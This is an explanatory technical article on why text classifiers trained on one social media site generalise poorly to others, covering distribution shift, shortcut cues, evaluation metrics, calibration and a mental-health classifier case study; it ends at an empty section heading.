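# Why text classifiers trained on one social media site fail on another

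## What a classifier learns from one site, and how failure on another is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Social media companies use classifiers to find hateful or threatening posts, and researchers use them to estimate how common a kind of language is among a site's users. To build one, people collect posts, label each one with a category, and adjust a statistical model until its output matches the labels. The classifier often works very well on new posts from the same collection but badly on posts from anywhere else. The site or dataset that supplied the training posts is called the source, and the one where people use the classifier is called the target. Distribution shift is any difference between the two in how texts and labels occur together.

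Pall and Yadav (2026) report a typical case in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*. They trained four models to distinguish posts about depression, anxiety and stress from normal ones, using about 35,600 labelled posts from a dataset shared on Kaggle. On held-out posts from that dataset, the models reached an AUC of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a collection of Reddit comments, two of the models scored about 0.64. The other two, whose earlier training had included comments from that collection, scored only slightly higher, at 0.69 and 0.70. All four scored about 0.60 on tweets.

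### From labelled posts to a score

A classifier usually starts from a pretrained language model. Pall and Yadav used BERT and three of its descendants. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages, the first of which needs no labels. They hid a random 15% of the word pieces in 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and trained a network to predict the missing pieces from the text on both sides. At the same time, they trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another. A network that predicts missing pieces well has learned a lot about grammar and about which words tend to appear together.

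Fine-tuning is the second stage, and it is where the labels come in. BERT places a special marker in front of every post. After twelve layers of processing, the smaller version of the network has turned that marker into a list of 768 numbers, $C$, which serves as a summary of the whole post. One new layer, a table of weights $W$ with a row for each class, converts the summary into scores:

$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

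The softmax function makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. For each training post, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct label, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. For a two-class task, this includes the 1,536 new weights and the 110 million old ones. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times, 32 examples at a step, and reported that this took an hour or less on a single specialised chip.

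The penalty does not depend on why a post has its label. If most of the posts labeled depressed in the source came from one forum, that forum's in-jokes may lower the penalty about as much as expressions of despair do. A cue that predicts the label only because of how the data was collected is called a shortcut.

With several classes, a classifier usually assigns a post to the class with the highest score. With two, it labels a post positive when the score passes a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, scored about 500 million comments with Perspective, Google's classifier for toxic language, and counted those above 0.6 as toxic. Under Perspective's guidelines, a score of 0.6 means roughly six in ten readers would find the comment toxic. The threshold is chosen separately from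 the model, and one that suits the source site may be wrong for the target even where the scores still rank posts correctly.

### Why a random split gives no warning

Researchers normally test a classifier on posts held back from training. Pall and Yadav trained on a random 70% of their dataset and divided the rest equally between tuning and a final test. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training posts, but not against one that relies on the in-jokes, because they are as common in the held-back posts as in the training posts. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) states that spurious correlations in the training data will generally hold in the test data when both come from the same distribution.

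In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared classifiers' scores on random splits with their scores on new samples from similar sources, such as a later year of the same news headlines. Scores were lower on the new samples in all seven language tasks they tested. The largest drop was for a BERT-based classifier that detected whether two neighbouring words in a sentence from a book had been swapped. It made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, but only 45% fewer on sentences from a different collection of books. For sorting headlines by topic, the reduction in errors fell from 68% to 62%. The team also tried a deliberately hard split, testing only on the longest sentences, but this still overestimated performance on the new samples in five of the seven tasks. They recommended collecting several independent test sets.

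A user would expect the model to handle all of those new samples. Moving to a different social media site is a bigger change. Yet random splits have been the standard test for decades, according to the review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), which also notes that models with near-perfect scores on them can fail drastically on other data.

### What differs between sites

Length is the most obvious difference. The average post in Pall and Yadav's source had 118 words, compared with 13.5 for the average Reddit comment and 19 for the average tweet. Vocabulary and content change with length, since a long post has room for a history of symptoms that usually wouldn't fit in a tweet.

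Sites also differ in how deeply replies can nest. According to *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024), Instagram and YouTube limit replies to a single level, while Twitter and Reddit allow replies to replies. A comment six levels down, such as "exactly, and then he did it again", may mean nothing without the comments above it, and a classifier that scores posts one at a time has no access to them.

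Sites also differ in their users and what they talk about. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compared conservatives on Truth Social and on Reddit. Toxicity varied much less from user to user on Truth Social. Reddit was more toxic on most of the large topics, including racial politics, but Truth Social was more toxic on conflict between the parties. Which of two sites is more toxic can therefore depend on the topic.

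Moderation determines which posts remain online for researchers to collect. On Reddit, each community has its own rules and moderators. Twitter has moderated centrally and has often deleted openly hateful tweets early, according to *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023), whereas Gab has kept almost everything. A sample from Twitter therefore probably contains fewer openly hateful posts than a sample from Gab. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies of the European Union's database of moderation decisions, which found that large platforms differ in the kinds of content they act on and in their reported use of automation.

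Partly as a result, the classes occur at very different rates. Avalle and colleagues put the share of toxic comments at 1% in Reddit's science community and 19% in the news and politics sections of Voat, a lightly moderated imitation of Reddit that has since closed. Within Reddit, the share ranged from 1% to 9%. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* followed two communities from Reddit to Voat after Reddit banned them, and found that the toxic share rose from 21% to 30% in one and from 29% to 36% in the other.

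These rates deserve some caution because they come from classifiers, which may not work equally well on every site. Avalle and colleagues saw similar patterns on all eight platforms they studied (for instance, longer conversations were nearly always more toxic) and suggested that models trained on one platform might work on others. The same caution applies here, because these patterns were also measured with classifiers. They repeated the core analyses with two other classifiers, but agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence than agreement with human readers on each site, and a trend can hold even when a classifier mislabels many individual comments.

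Some differences between datasets come from the researchers and would exist even if the sites were identical. Researchers may search for posts by keyword or take whole communities, and they may ask readers to label each post or label posts by the forum they came from. Pall and Yadav converted the emotion labels on their Reddit comments, changing anger to "stress" and sadness to "depression", and a model can lose points on such a test even when it classifies the comments correctly.

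### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the text of a post and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ describes how often each text occurs with each label, and it factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes between sites but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. People write differently on the two sites, but any given text would get the same label on both. Suppose the source is full of posts like "I have not slept properly since March and I no longer see a reason to get up", and the target has "cant get up again whats the point". Readers on both sites would label both posts as depressive, but the classifier had no training examples in the second style.

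In label shift, $p(y)$ differs between the sites but $p(x\mid y)$ is the same. For example, "You are an idiot, go away" is a typical hostile comment on both sites, but the researchers balanced the source dataset, so half of its comments are hostile, compared with one in twenty on the target.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. For example, readers on a gaming forum label "get wrecked, loser" as banter between friends, while readers on a support forum for bullied teenagers label the same words as abuse. A classifier that receives only the words gives them the same label on both forums, so it must be wrong on at least one.

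The three can be hard to tell apart, and real pairs of sites usually show some of each. Label shift alone also changes $p(y\mid x)$ for ambiguous posts, by Bayes' rule. Suppose a phrase is three times as common in hostile comments as in others. If half the comments on the source site are hostile, a comment there with that phrase has a 75% chance of being hostile. If only 5% are hostile on the target site, the chance there is 14%. This isn't concept shift, because hostility means the same thing on both sites, but a classifier trained on the source will overestimate how likely target comments with the phrase are to be hostile.

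### Measures and their chance levels

Accuracy is the share of posts that a classifier labels correctly. A classifier can score well by always giving the most common label, so the no-skill level for accuracy is the share of posts in the largest class.

The other measures of decisions are based on recall and precision, which are calculated for each class. Recall is the share of posts truly in the class that the classifier finds. Precision is the share of posts the classifier assigns to the class that truly belong there. Balanced accuracy is recall averaged over the classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that it equals the accuracy the classifier would have if every class were equally common. With $n$ classes, any classifier that ignores the text has a balanced accuracy of $1/n$ on average.

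F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is its average over the classes:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}$$

Here $1/n$ is only the most that a classifier without skill can expect. It gets there by handing out labels in the proportions in which they really occur, and otherwise it scores less. Take two equally common classes and a program that gives every post the same label. For that label, recall is 100% and precision 50%, so F1 is 67%. For the other label F1 is zero. The average is 33%, although accuracy is 50%. (Opitz also warns of a second formula that goes by the name macro-F1, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two can differ by as much as 0.5.)

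AUC and precision-recall area measure how well a classifier's scores separate positive posts from negative ones, without setting a threshold. AUC is the probability that a random positive post scores higher than a random negative one, so random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. Precision-recall area summarises the classifier's precision as the threshold drops and recall rises. Its chance level is the share of positives in the data (*Metrics reloaded*, 2022), so it varies between datasets.

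Calibration is a different matter from ranking. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it by example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the error they sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

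A calibration error of zero is perfect, but there is no chance level, because a classifier that does no better than guessing can still be well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The following table gives the results for a program that assigns every post the same label and score.

| Measure | Two equally common classes | 5% positive, answer always "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 95% |
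| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 33% | 49% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Calibration error | 0 if it states 50% confidence, 0.5 if it states 100% | 0 if it states 95% confidence, 0.05 if it states 100% |

"Near chance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure and the mix of classes. On the Reddit comments, Pall and Yadav's version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, had an accuracy of 0.77, a macro-F1 of 0.30 and an AUC of 0.64. They give a macro-F1 of 0.224 for always answering "normal", which by the formula implies that about 81% of the comments were normal. So the model was less accurate than always answering "normal", slightly better on macro-F1, and clearly better than chance at ranking. (Their matching figure for tweets, 0.266, does not fit the 43.6% share of normal tweets they report, which gives 0.15.) On tweets, the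 same model had a calibration error of 0.51 and an accuracy of 0.46. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been around 97%.

### How prevalence changes precision

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hostile comments and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 comments of which 500 are hostile, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, and precision is 90%. Now let 50 of the 1,000 be hostile. It flags 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, and precision is 45/140, or about 32%. The classifier is exactly as good at telling the two kinds apart as before. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the relation as

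$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{p(\text{negative}) \times \text{false positive rate}}{\text{share of posts flagged}}$$

and the second case gives $1 - (0.95 \times 0.10)/0.14 \approx 0.32$.

Toxicity can be much rarer than 5%. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found it in about 0.76% of discussions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. At that rate, the same classifier would have a precision of about 6%, so a moderator would read about fifteen false alarms for every real case.

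Precision-recall area also falls as prevalence falls. Many researchers prefer it to AUC for rare classes, and *Metrics reloaded* shows why with a simulation in which AUC is 0.95 and average precision, a standard estimate of that area, is 0.32. McDermott and colleagues dispute that precision-recall area is generally better for rare classes. They argue that AUC counts every ranking mistake equally, while precision-recall area gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring posts, so the choice should depend on which mistakes matter most. For comparisons between sites, AUC has the advantage that its chance level is 0.5 at any prevalence.

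In a two-class task, pure label shift leaves recall within each class unchanged, so balanced accuracy and AUC stay the same apart from sampling noise. In the example above, balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases, but macro-F1 drops from 90% to 71%. A lower macro-F1 on the target may therefore reflect only a rarer class, while a large fall in AUC needs another explanation. This holds only approximately with four classes, as in Pall and Yadav's study, because AUC then compares each class with a changing mixture of the others, but that effect is far too small to explain a fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.60.

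## How a decision boundary that works on one site fails on another

If class frequencies can't explain the fall in AUC, the classifier must be ranking posts worse on the new site. A classifier with only two cues, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how that can happen.

Suppose a classifier has to pick out depressive posts, which make up half the posts on both sites. Cue A is whether the wording expresses despair, as far as the classifier can tell. It agrees with the label 70% of the time on both sites. Cue B is a habit of the source site, such as a hashtag that people in its depression forum add to their posts. The hashtag agrees with the label 95% of the time on the source site but only 50% of the time on the target site, where people add it to posts of every kind. Among posts with the same label, the two cues are independent.

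### The boundary that training finds

Let $a$ be 1 if the wording expresses despair and −1 if not, and let $b$ be 1 if the post has the hashtag and −1 if not. Because the classes are balanced and the cues are independent within each class, Bayes' rule turns the log odds into a sum with one term per cue:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{depressive}\mid a,b)}{p(\text{other}\mid a,b)} = a\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}+b\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 0.85a+2.94b$$

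These weights give the lowest possible average penalty on the source site, so training approaches them as the data grow. The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. Since the weight on meaning (0.85) is smaller than the weight on the hashtag (2.94), the hashtag always determines the decision.

| Despair in the wording | Hashtag | Score | Stated chance of "depressive" | Truly depressive, source | Truly depressive, target | Share of posts, source | Share of posts, target |
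|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3.79 | 98% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 25% |
| no | yes | 2.10 | 89% | 89% | 30% | 16% | 25% |
| yes | no | −2.10 | 11% | 11% | 70% | 16% | 25% |
| no | no | −3.79 | 2% | 2% | 30% | 34% | 25% |

Accuracy is therefore 95% in the source and 50% in the target, which is no better than chance. The AUC in the target is still better than chance. In a quarter of random pairs of one depressive and one non-depressive post, only the depressive post has the hashtag, and it scores higher. In another quarter, only the non-depressive post has it, and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining half, both posts have the hashtag or neither does, so the ranking depends on meaning. The depressive post then scores higher with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the two tie with probability 0.42, which gives 0.70 if a tie counts as half. The AUC is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.60, compared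 with 0.97 in the source.

Both figures are close to those for Pall and Yadav's models on their source data and on tweets. This is not evidence that their models relied on a hashtag, because many other mixtures of cues would produce the same two numbers.

### Threshold, orientation and lost information

The four kinds of post form the corners of a square, with meaning on the horizontal axis and the hashtag on the vertical axis. The boundary learned on the source site is a nearly horizontal line through the middle, with the hashtag posts above it. Changing the threshold moves the line up or down, but tilting it requires changing the weights.

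Raising the classifier's threshold from a predicted probability of 50% to 95% recovers some of the lost accuracy. The classifier then flags only posts with both cues. It finds 35% of the depressive posts and correctly leaves 85% of the others unflagged, for an accuracy of 60%, the highest any threshold achieves.

The boundary's slope is also wrong. On the target site, the best weight for the hashtag is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero, while the best weight for meaning is still 0.85. The best boundary is therefore a vertical line, 74 degrees from the learned one. Refitting the weights raises accuracy to 70% and AUC to 0.70.

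At 70%, accuracy is still 25 points below the 95% reached on the source. No line through this square can recover those points, because the hashtag that helped predict the label in the source carries no information about it in the target. Only a new cue would help, such as a better reading of what the post means. Of the 45 points lost, 10 come from a misplaced threshold, 10 from a boundary with the wrong orientation and 25 from lost information.

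Now suppose the hashtag agrees with the label only 30% of the time in the target, perhaps because therapists there use it to advertise. Accuracy drops to 30%, which is below chance, and adjusting the threshold can raise it only to 50%. Refitting gives the hashtag a weight of −0.85 and restores accuracy to 70%. When a classifier does reliably worse than chance, the cue it uses is still informative, but the cue's weight has the wrong sign.

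| | Source | Target, hashtag agrees 50% | Target, hashtag agrees 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source boundary | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy, best threshold | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy, refitted weights | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC, source weights | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Pure label shift leaves the ranking of posts intact, so only the threshold is wrong. For example, if both cues are as reliable as on the source site but only 5% of target posts are depressive, the correct log odds are 2.94 lower for every post, and the classifier should flag a post only when both cues are present. This change raises precision from 50% to 70% but cuts recall from 95% to about 67%.

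*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier for several categories of unsafe text whose decision threshold failed on text from a different domain. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one version had a macro-F1 of 0.178 on that text. With a separate threshold for each category, it reached 0.603, but this overstates the improvement because the developers chose the thresholds on the test posts themselves. For a later version, they rescaled the scores and set the thresholds on 172 posts, then tested on 348 others, and macro-F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.603. Recalibrating the earlier version on data from its own domain had brought macro-F1 to only 0.218. Models that forecast hostile conversations have shown the same problem, as a later section describes.

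Lost information is common in short replies, because reweighting a reply's own words cannot supply the context of the comment above it. Telling the three failures apart requires labelled posts from the target site. Researchers can use some of those posts to choose a new threshold and then to refit the last layer, testing on the rest after each change. Any remaining gap may be due to lost information, but in a large network the earlier layers may also be discarding cues that a model trained on the target site would keep.

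### Why training prefers the site habit

In the example, following the hashtag is correct on the source site. A classifier that always answers 50% has an average penalty of 0.693. Using meaning alone lowers the penalty to 0.611, using the hashtag alone lowers it to 0.199, and using both lowers it to 0.183. Meaning therefore reduces the penalty by 0.082 on its own, but by only 0.016 once the classifier uses the hashtag. Learning to read the post reduces the penalty less when the classifier already has a better shortcut.

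In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule about the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner picks the model that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. The description has a fixed length, but the corrections grow with the number of examples $N$, so a complicated cue reduces the total only when $N$ is large enough. Suppose that reading for meaning adds 10,000 bits to the description. If there is no hashtag to use, meaning saves 0.119 bits per post and becomes worthwhile after about 84,000 posts. If the learner already uses the hashtag, meaning saves only 0.023 bits per post and becomes worthwhile after about 433,000.

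More data does not always help, though. According to Marty and colleagues, more data eventually favours the stable cue if that cue is more complicated than the shortcut but predicts the training labels better. If the most predictive solution is to work out where each example came from and apply the patterns specific to that place, more data eventually favours that solution instead. Small neural networks behaved in both ways on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The hashtag in the example is both simple and highly predictive on the source site, so adding posts from that site would never reduce its weight.

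A classifier can also rely on a shortcut when a more accurate cue is available. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a task with a stable cue that always gave the right label and a shortcut that agreed with it 90% of the time. They made the shortcut's values ten times larger and added 298 columns of random noise. A linear model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but it scored below 40% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

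When many solutions fit the training data perfectly, this kind of training gradually moves towards the one that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights. A weight of 0.1 on the large shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the stable cue, so relying on the shortcut keeps the weights small. The shortcut gets a tenth of the training examples wrong, but the model can correct those by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new examples. Puli and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

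*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses *shortcut* to mean a cue that is easy to use. It separates how well a cue predicts the label from how available it is to the model, and varies the two independently in synthetic data. Linear models showed relatively little bias towards the more available cue, while networks with a single hidden layer favoured it. This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' result, since they made their shortcut unusually large, but the two results suggest that the details of a toy model matter a good deal.

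The order in which a network learns features also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a label that depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is useful alone. Sarcasm is a little like this, since "great" can mean its opposite depending on the words around it. A third input, the shortcut, agreed with the label in almost every training example. They proved that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that this hinders it from learning the real rule. The network ends up right on nearly all examples where the shortcut holds and wrong on nearly all where it fails. The proof assumes that these exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions are a fixed share of the data, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually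 learns the real rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

These are small models. A pretrained network starts with much more knowledge about language, and it may ignore a cue that looks useful in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa rely on such cues. They had a language model propose surface patterns that might reveal the label, and kept those that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edited each pattern out of example texts while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's score for the associated label fell, the classifier was using the pattern.

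In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, ten patterns passed the statistical filter. BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold but had no reliable effect on either model. The test found no shortcuts in film reviews, which is reassuring because the patterns there were mostly words of praise and blame, and those words are what the task is about.

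The results for toxic comments were worse. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in CivilComments, a large set of comments on news sites, and six involved mentions of groups such as religions or races. Both models relied on the patterns. BERT's average accuracy was about 93%, but it fell to 59% on the worst subset when the researchers divided the comments by label and by the group mentioned. RoBERTa relied on fewer of the sentence-pair shortcuts than BERT, but did slightly worse here, at 56%. A stronger pretrained model therefore does not seem to protect against shortcuts in general. The method also finds only patterns that a short piece of code can check, so it misses differences in topic and style, which matter when a classifier moves between sites.

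### Why confidence stays high

On the source site, the two-cue classifier is perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 95%. On the target site, its average confidence is 93.4%, but its accuracy is only 50%. Its calibration error rises from zero to 0.43, close to the 0.51 of Pall and Yadav's RoBERTa on tweets.

The classifier's confidence barely changes on the target site because it depends only on the cues in each post, and the target site has plenty of posts with the hashtag and plenty without. Detecting that the hashtag has lost its connection with depression requires labeled posts from the target site.

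A classifier can also be very confident about posts unlike any in its training data. The softmax score depends on which side of the boundary a post falls and how far from it, but not on how close the post is to the nearest training post. The network may map a tweet full of slang to a point far from the boundary, in a region where the source had no posts. If the score there is 5.88, the stated confidence is 99.7%, even though no training data from that region supports it.

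*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes that large language models also tend to be overconfident when they classify text from a few examples in the prompt. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to state their confidence more accurately on mathematics problems. Their calibration also improved on general-knowledge questions, but it was still imperfect outside the training material. Baszta, by contrast, was underconfident on the new domain, which is why a threshold of 0.5 let so much unsafe text through.

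### A bound on the target error

The best-known theoretical result on this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier $h$ from a given family $H$, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features, it limits the error on the target:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

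Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, 0.05 in the example.

The middle term measures how different the source and target texts are for this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of source texts and some share of target texts. The term is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs. In the example, the pair with the largest gap is a classifier that classifies by meaning and one that classifies by the hashtag. They disagree on 32% of source posts and 50% of target posts, so the term is 0.18.

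Nobody needs labels to estimate this. Ben-David and colleagues show that it is enough to train a classifier to guess which site a text came from. If its error rate on equal numbers of posts is $e$, the term is about $1-2e$. The best guesser in the example answers "source" whenever the two cues match, and it is wrong 41% of the time, which again gives 0.18. (With a finite sample, the full theorem adds a correction that shrinks as the number of unlabelled posts grows.)

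The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the family makes on the two sites. In the example, the classifier that follows the hashtag has the smallest total, 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, compared with 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 for the one that follows meaning.

Concept shift makes $\lambda$ large whatever family of classifiers is used. If two sites had the same texts but gave opposite labels to 20% of them, any classifier would be wrong about each of those texts on one site or the other, so $\lambda$ would be at least 0.20. Better training on the source site cannot lower it. No one can calculate $\lambda$ without labels from the target site, so people often just assume it is small.

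For the two-cue classifier, the bound is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.55 = 0.78. The true error is 0.50, so the bound holds, but it would also have held if the error had been 0.10. It is an upper limit that has to hold for every classifier in the family, which also makes it a poor guide to which one will transfer. The second and third terms are the same for all of them, so the bound ranks classifiers only by their source error. The bound is 1.03 for the classifier that follows meaning and 0.78 for the one that follows the hashtag, even though the first has the lower target error, 0.30 compared with 0.50.

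The middle term may also be large for harmless reasons. If every post on the target ended with the site's name, a classifier could tell the two sites apart perfectly and the term would be 1, but a toxicity classifier that ignored the name would be no less accurate. Pall and Yadav's long source posts are probably easy to tell from tweets, so a bound for their datasets would be of little use. The theorem does give three conditions that together guarantee success: low source error, texts that the classifier can't easily tell apart by site, and one rule that works on both sites.

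### Dividing a drop between texts and labels

Training a classifier on each site and testing it on the other does not show how much of a fall in accuracy comes from different texts and how much from a different relation between texts and labels. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) moved two synthetic datasets apart while keeping the labelling rule the same. A score based on this kind of cross-testing rose from 0.001 to 0.346, only because the models made errors on inputs they had never seen.

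Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing labels only on the kinds of text that both sites have. They train a second classifier to guess the site from the text. Source posts that it takes for target posts then get more weight, and so do target posts that it takes for source posts. The reweighted posts approximate a shared population. If $R_S(x)$ and $R_T(x)$ are the classifier's error rates on text $x$ under source and target labels, the rise in error splits into three parts:

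$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_S]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[R_S]}_{\text{more of the hard texts}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_T-R_S]}_{\text{changed labels}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[R_T]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_T]}_{\text{unfamiliar texts}}$$

For the two cues, the three parts are 0.7, 40.4 and 3.8 percentage points, which add up to the 45-point drop apart from rounding. The method counts nearly all of the drop as changed labels, even though readers on the two sites might agree about every post. The relation between the label and the two cues changed. A post with the hashtag and no despair is depressive 89% of the time in the source and 30% in the target. The same failure can therefore be covariate shift when $x$ is the whole text and concept shift when $x$ is only what the classifier extracts from it. Anyone using the method has to decide what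 to count as $x$ and should report that choice.

Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, withholding people's education. Accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and they attributed 6.3 points of the drop to changed labels and about 2 to changed inputs. Adding education to the model raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. They attributed 17.2 points of that drop to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to changed labels, and the remedy was to collect data on older people.

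They also examined a popular method that trains a network to produce features in which source and target look alike. On satellite images, an ordinary network lost 7.4 points between source and target, all because the inputs changed. The adapted network lost about 7.0 points, of which 1.7 came from changed inputs and 5.3 from a changed relation between features and labels. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, the method can reduce the divergence but raise $\lambda$ by nearly as much.

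The split requires the two sites to have texts in common. It also requires enough labelled posts from the target site to measure accuracy, but fewer than training a classifier would require. It works only for measures that average over individual posts, such as accuracy, so it can't be used for F1 or AUC.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether a change in the texts, or in how they are labelled, can greatly lower accuracy for some subgroup even when the average hardly moves. They studied a classifier of toxic comments from CivilComments, whose accuracy was only 1.3% lower on comments that mention women than on the rest. They found evidence that changed texts alone lowered accuracy by more than five points in a subgroup of at least 5% of the comments, but no evidence of harm from changed labels. The affected comments tended to be about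 politics, race and identity.

Oda's own method doesn't need the original classifier. It trains two models to predict which dataset an example came from, one using the text and the other using the text and its label. If the label improves the prediction, the labelling differs between the datasets in a way that the texts cannot explain. For the two cues, the text provides 0.017 units of information about the site and the label adds another 0.125, out of a possible 0.693. Because the two quantities cannot add up to more than that maximum, the label can add very little when the text alone almost identifies the site, as it can on social media. A small result is then inconclusive.

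Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that older definitions of concept shift are undefined when the source and target data don't overlap, because the source does not determine a label for a text that never occurs there. They instead pair each source example with nearby target examples and compare the labels within pairs, which always gives a result. They tested this on enzymes and images. For posts, the result would depend on what counts as nearby, and a long account of sleepless months may have no obvious neighbour among tweets.

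## Mental-health classifiers tested on Reddit comments and tweets

In the mental-health study by Pall and Yadav, the source and target data differed in text length, class frequencies and labelling procedure. The four models also had different prior training. BERT and RoBERTa had only general language training. Emotion-DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model in the same family, had also been trained to recognise emotions using several collections of text. GoEmotions-RoBERTa had been trained to do this using GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral.

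Pall and Yadav trained each model on the Kaggle posts five times, with different random settings. On 7,620 held-back posts, AUC was between 0.983 and 0.987, macro-F1 was between 0.862 and 0.883, and calibration error was about 0.06. They then tested the models on 6,257 comments from GoEmotions and 2,883 tweets from a collection with six emotion labels. They converted the comments' emotion labels to the models' labels: sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became "depression"; fear and nervousness became "anxiety"; anger and annoyance became "stress"; and nearly everything else became "normal". They converted the tweets' labels in a similar way.

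| Classifier | Tested on | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Reddit | 75.4% | 0.303 | 0.645 | 0.229 |
| RoBERTa | Reddit | 76.8% | 0.304 | 0.637 | 0.221 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | Reddit | 76.8% | 0.332 | 0.685 | 0.208 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | Reddit | 78.6% | 0.318 | 0.703 | 0.196 |
| Always "normal" | Reddit | about 81% | 0.224 | 0.5 | – |
| BERT | Twitter | 46.0% | 0.317 | 0.596 | 0.506 |
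| RoBERTa | Twitter | 46.0% | 0.284 | 0.603 | 0.514 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | Twitter | 40.9% | 0.290 | 0.611 | 0.542 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | Twitter | 46.6% | 0.306 | 0.605 | 0.499 |
| Always "normal" | Twitter | 43.6% | 0.15 | 0.5 | – |

Pall and Yadav count every model except GoEmotions-RoBERTa as independent of the Reddit collection, but they concede that Emotion-DistilRoBERTa's earlier training included GoEmotions. BERT and RoBERTa therefore have the Reddit figures least affected by this overlap, and those figures are also the lowest.

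On Reddit, all four models were less accurate than a program that always answers "normal". On Twitter, three of them beat that program by two or three points and Emotion-DistilRoBERTa did worse. All four models had a higher macro-F1 than the program on both sites, because they recognised some posts from the other classes. Rescaling the scores with labelled posts from the target site removed most of the calibration error but hardly changed AUC, as a later section describes.

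### What the classifiers answered

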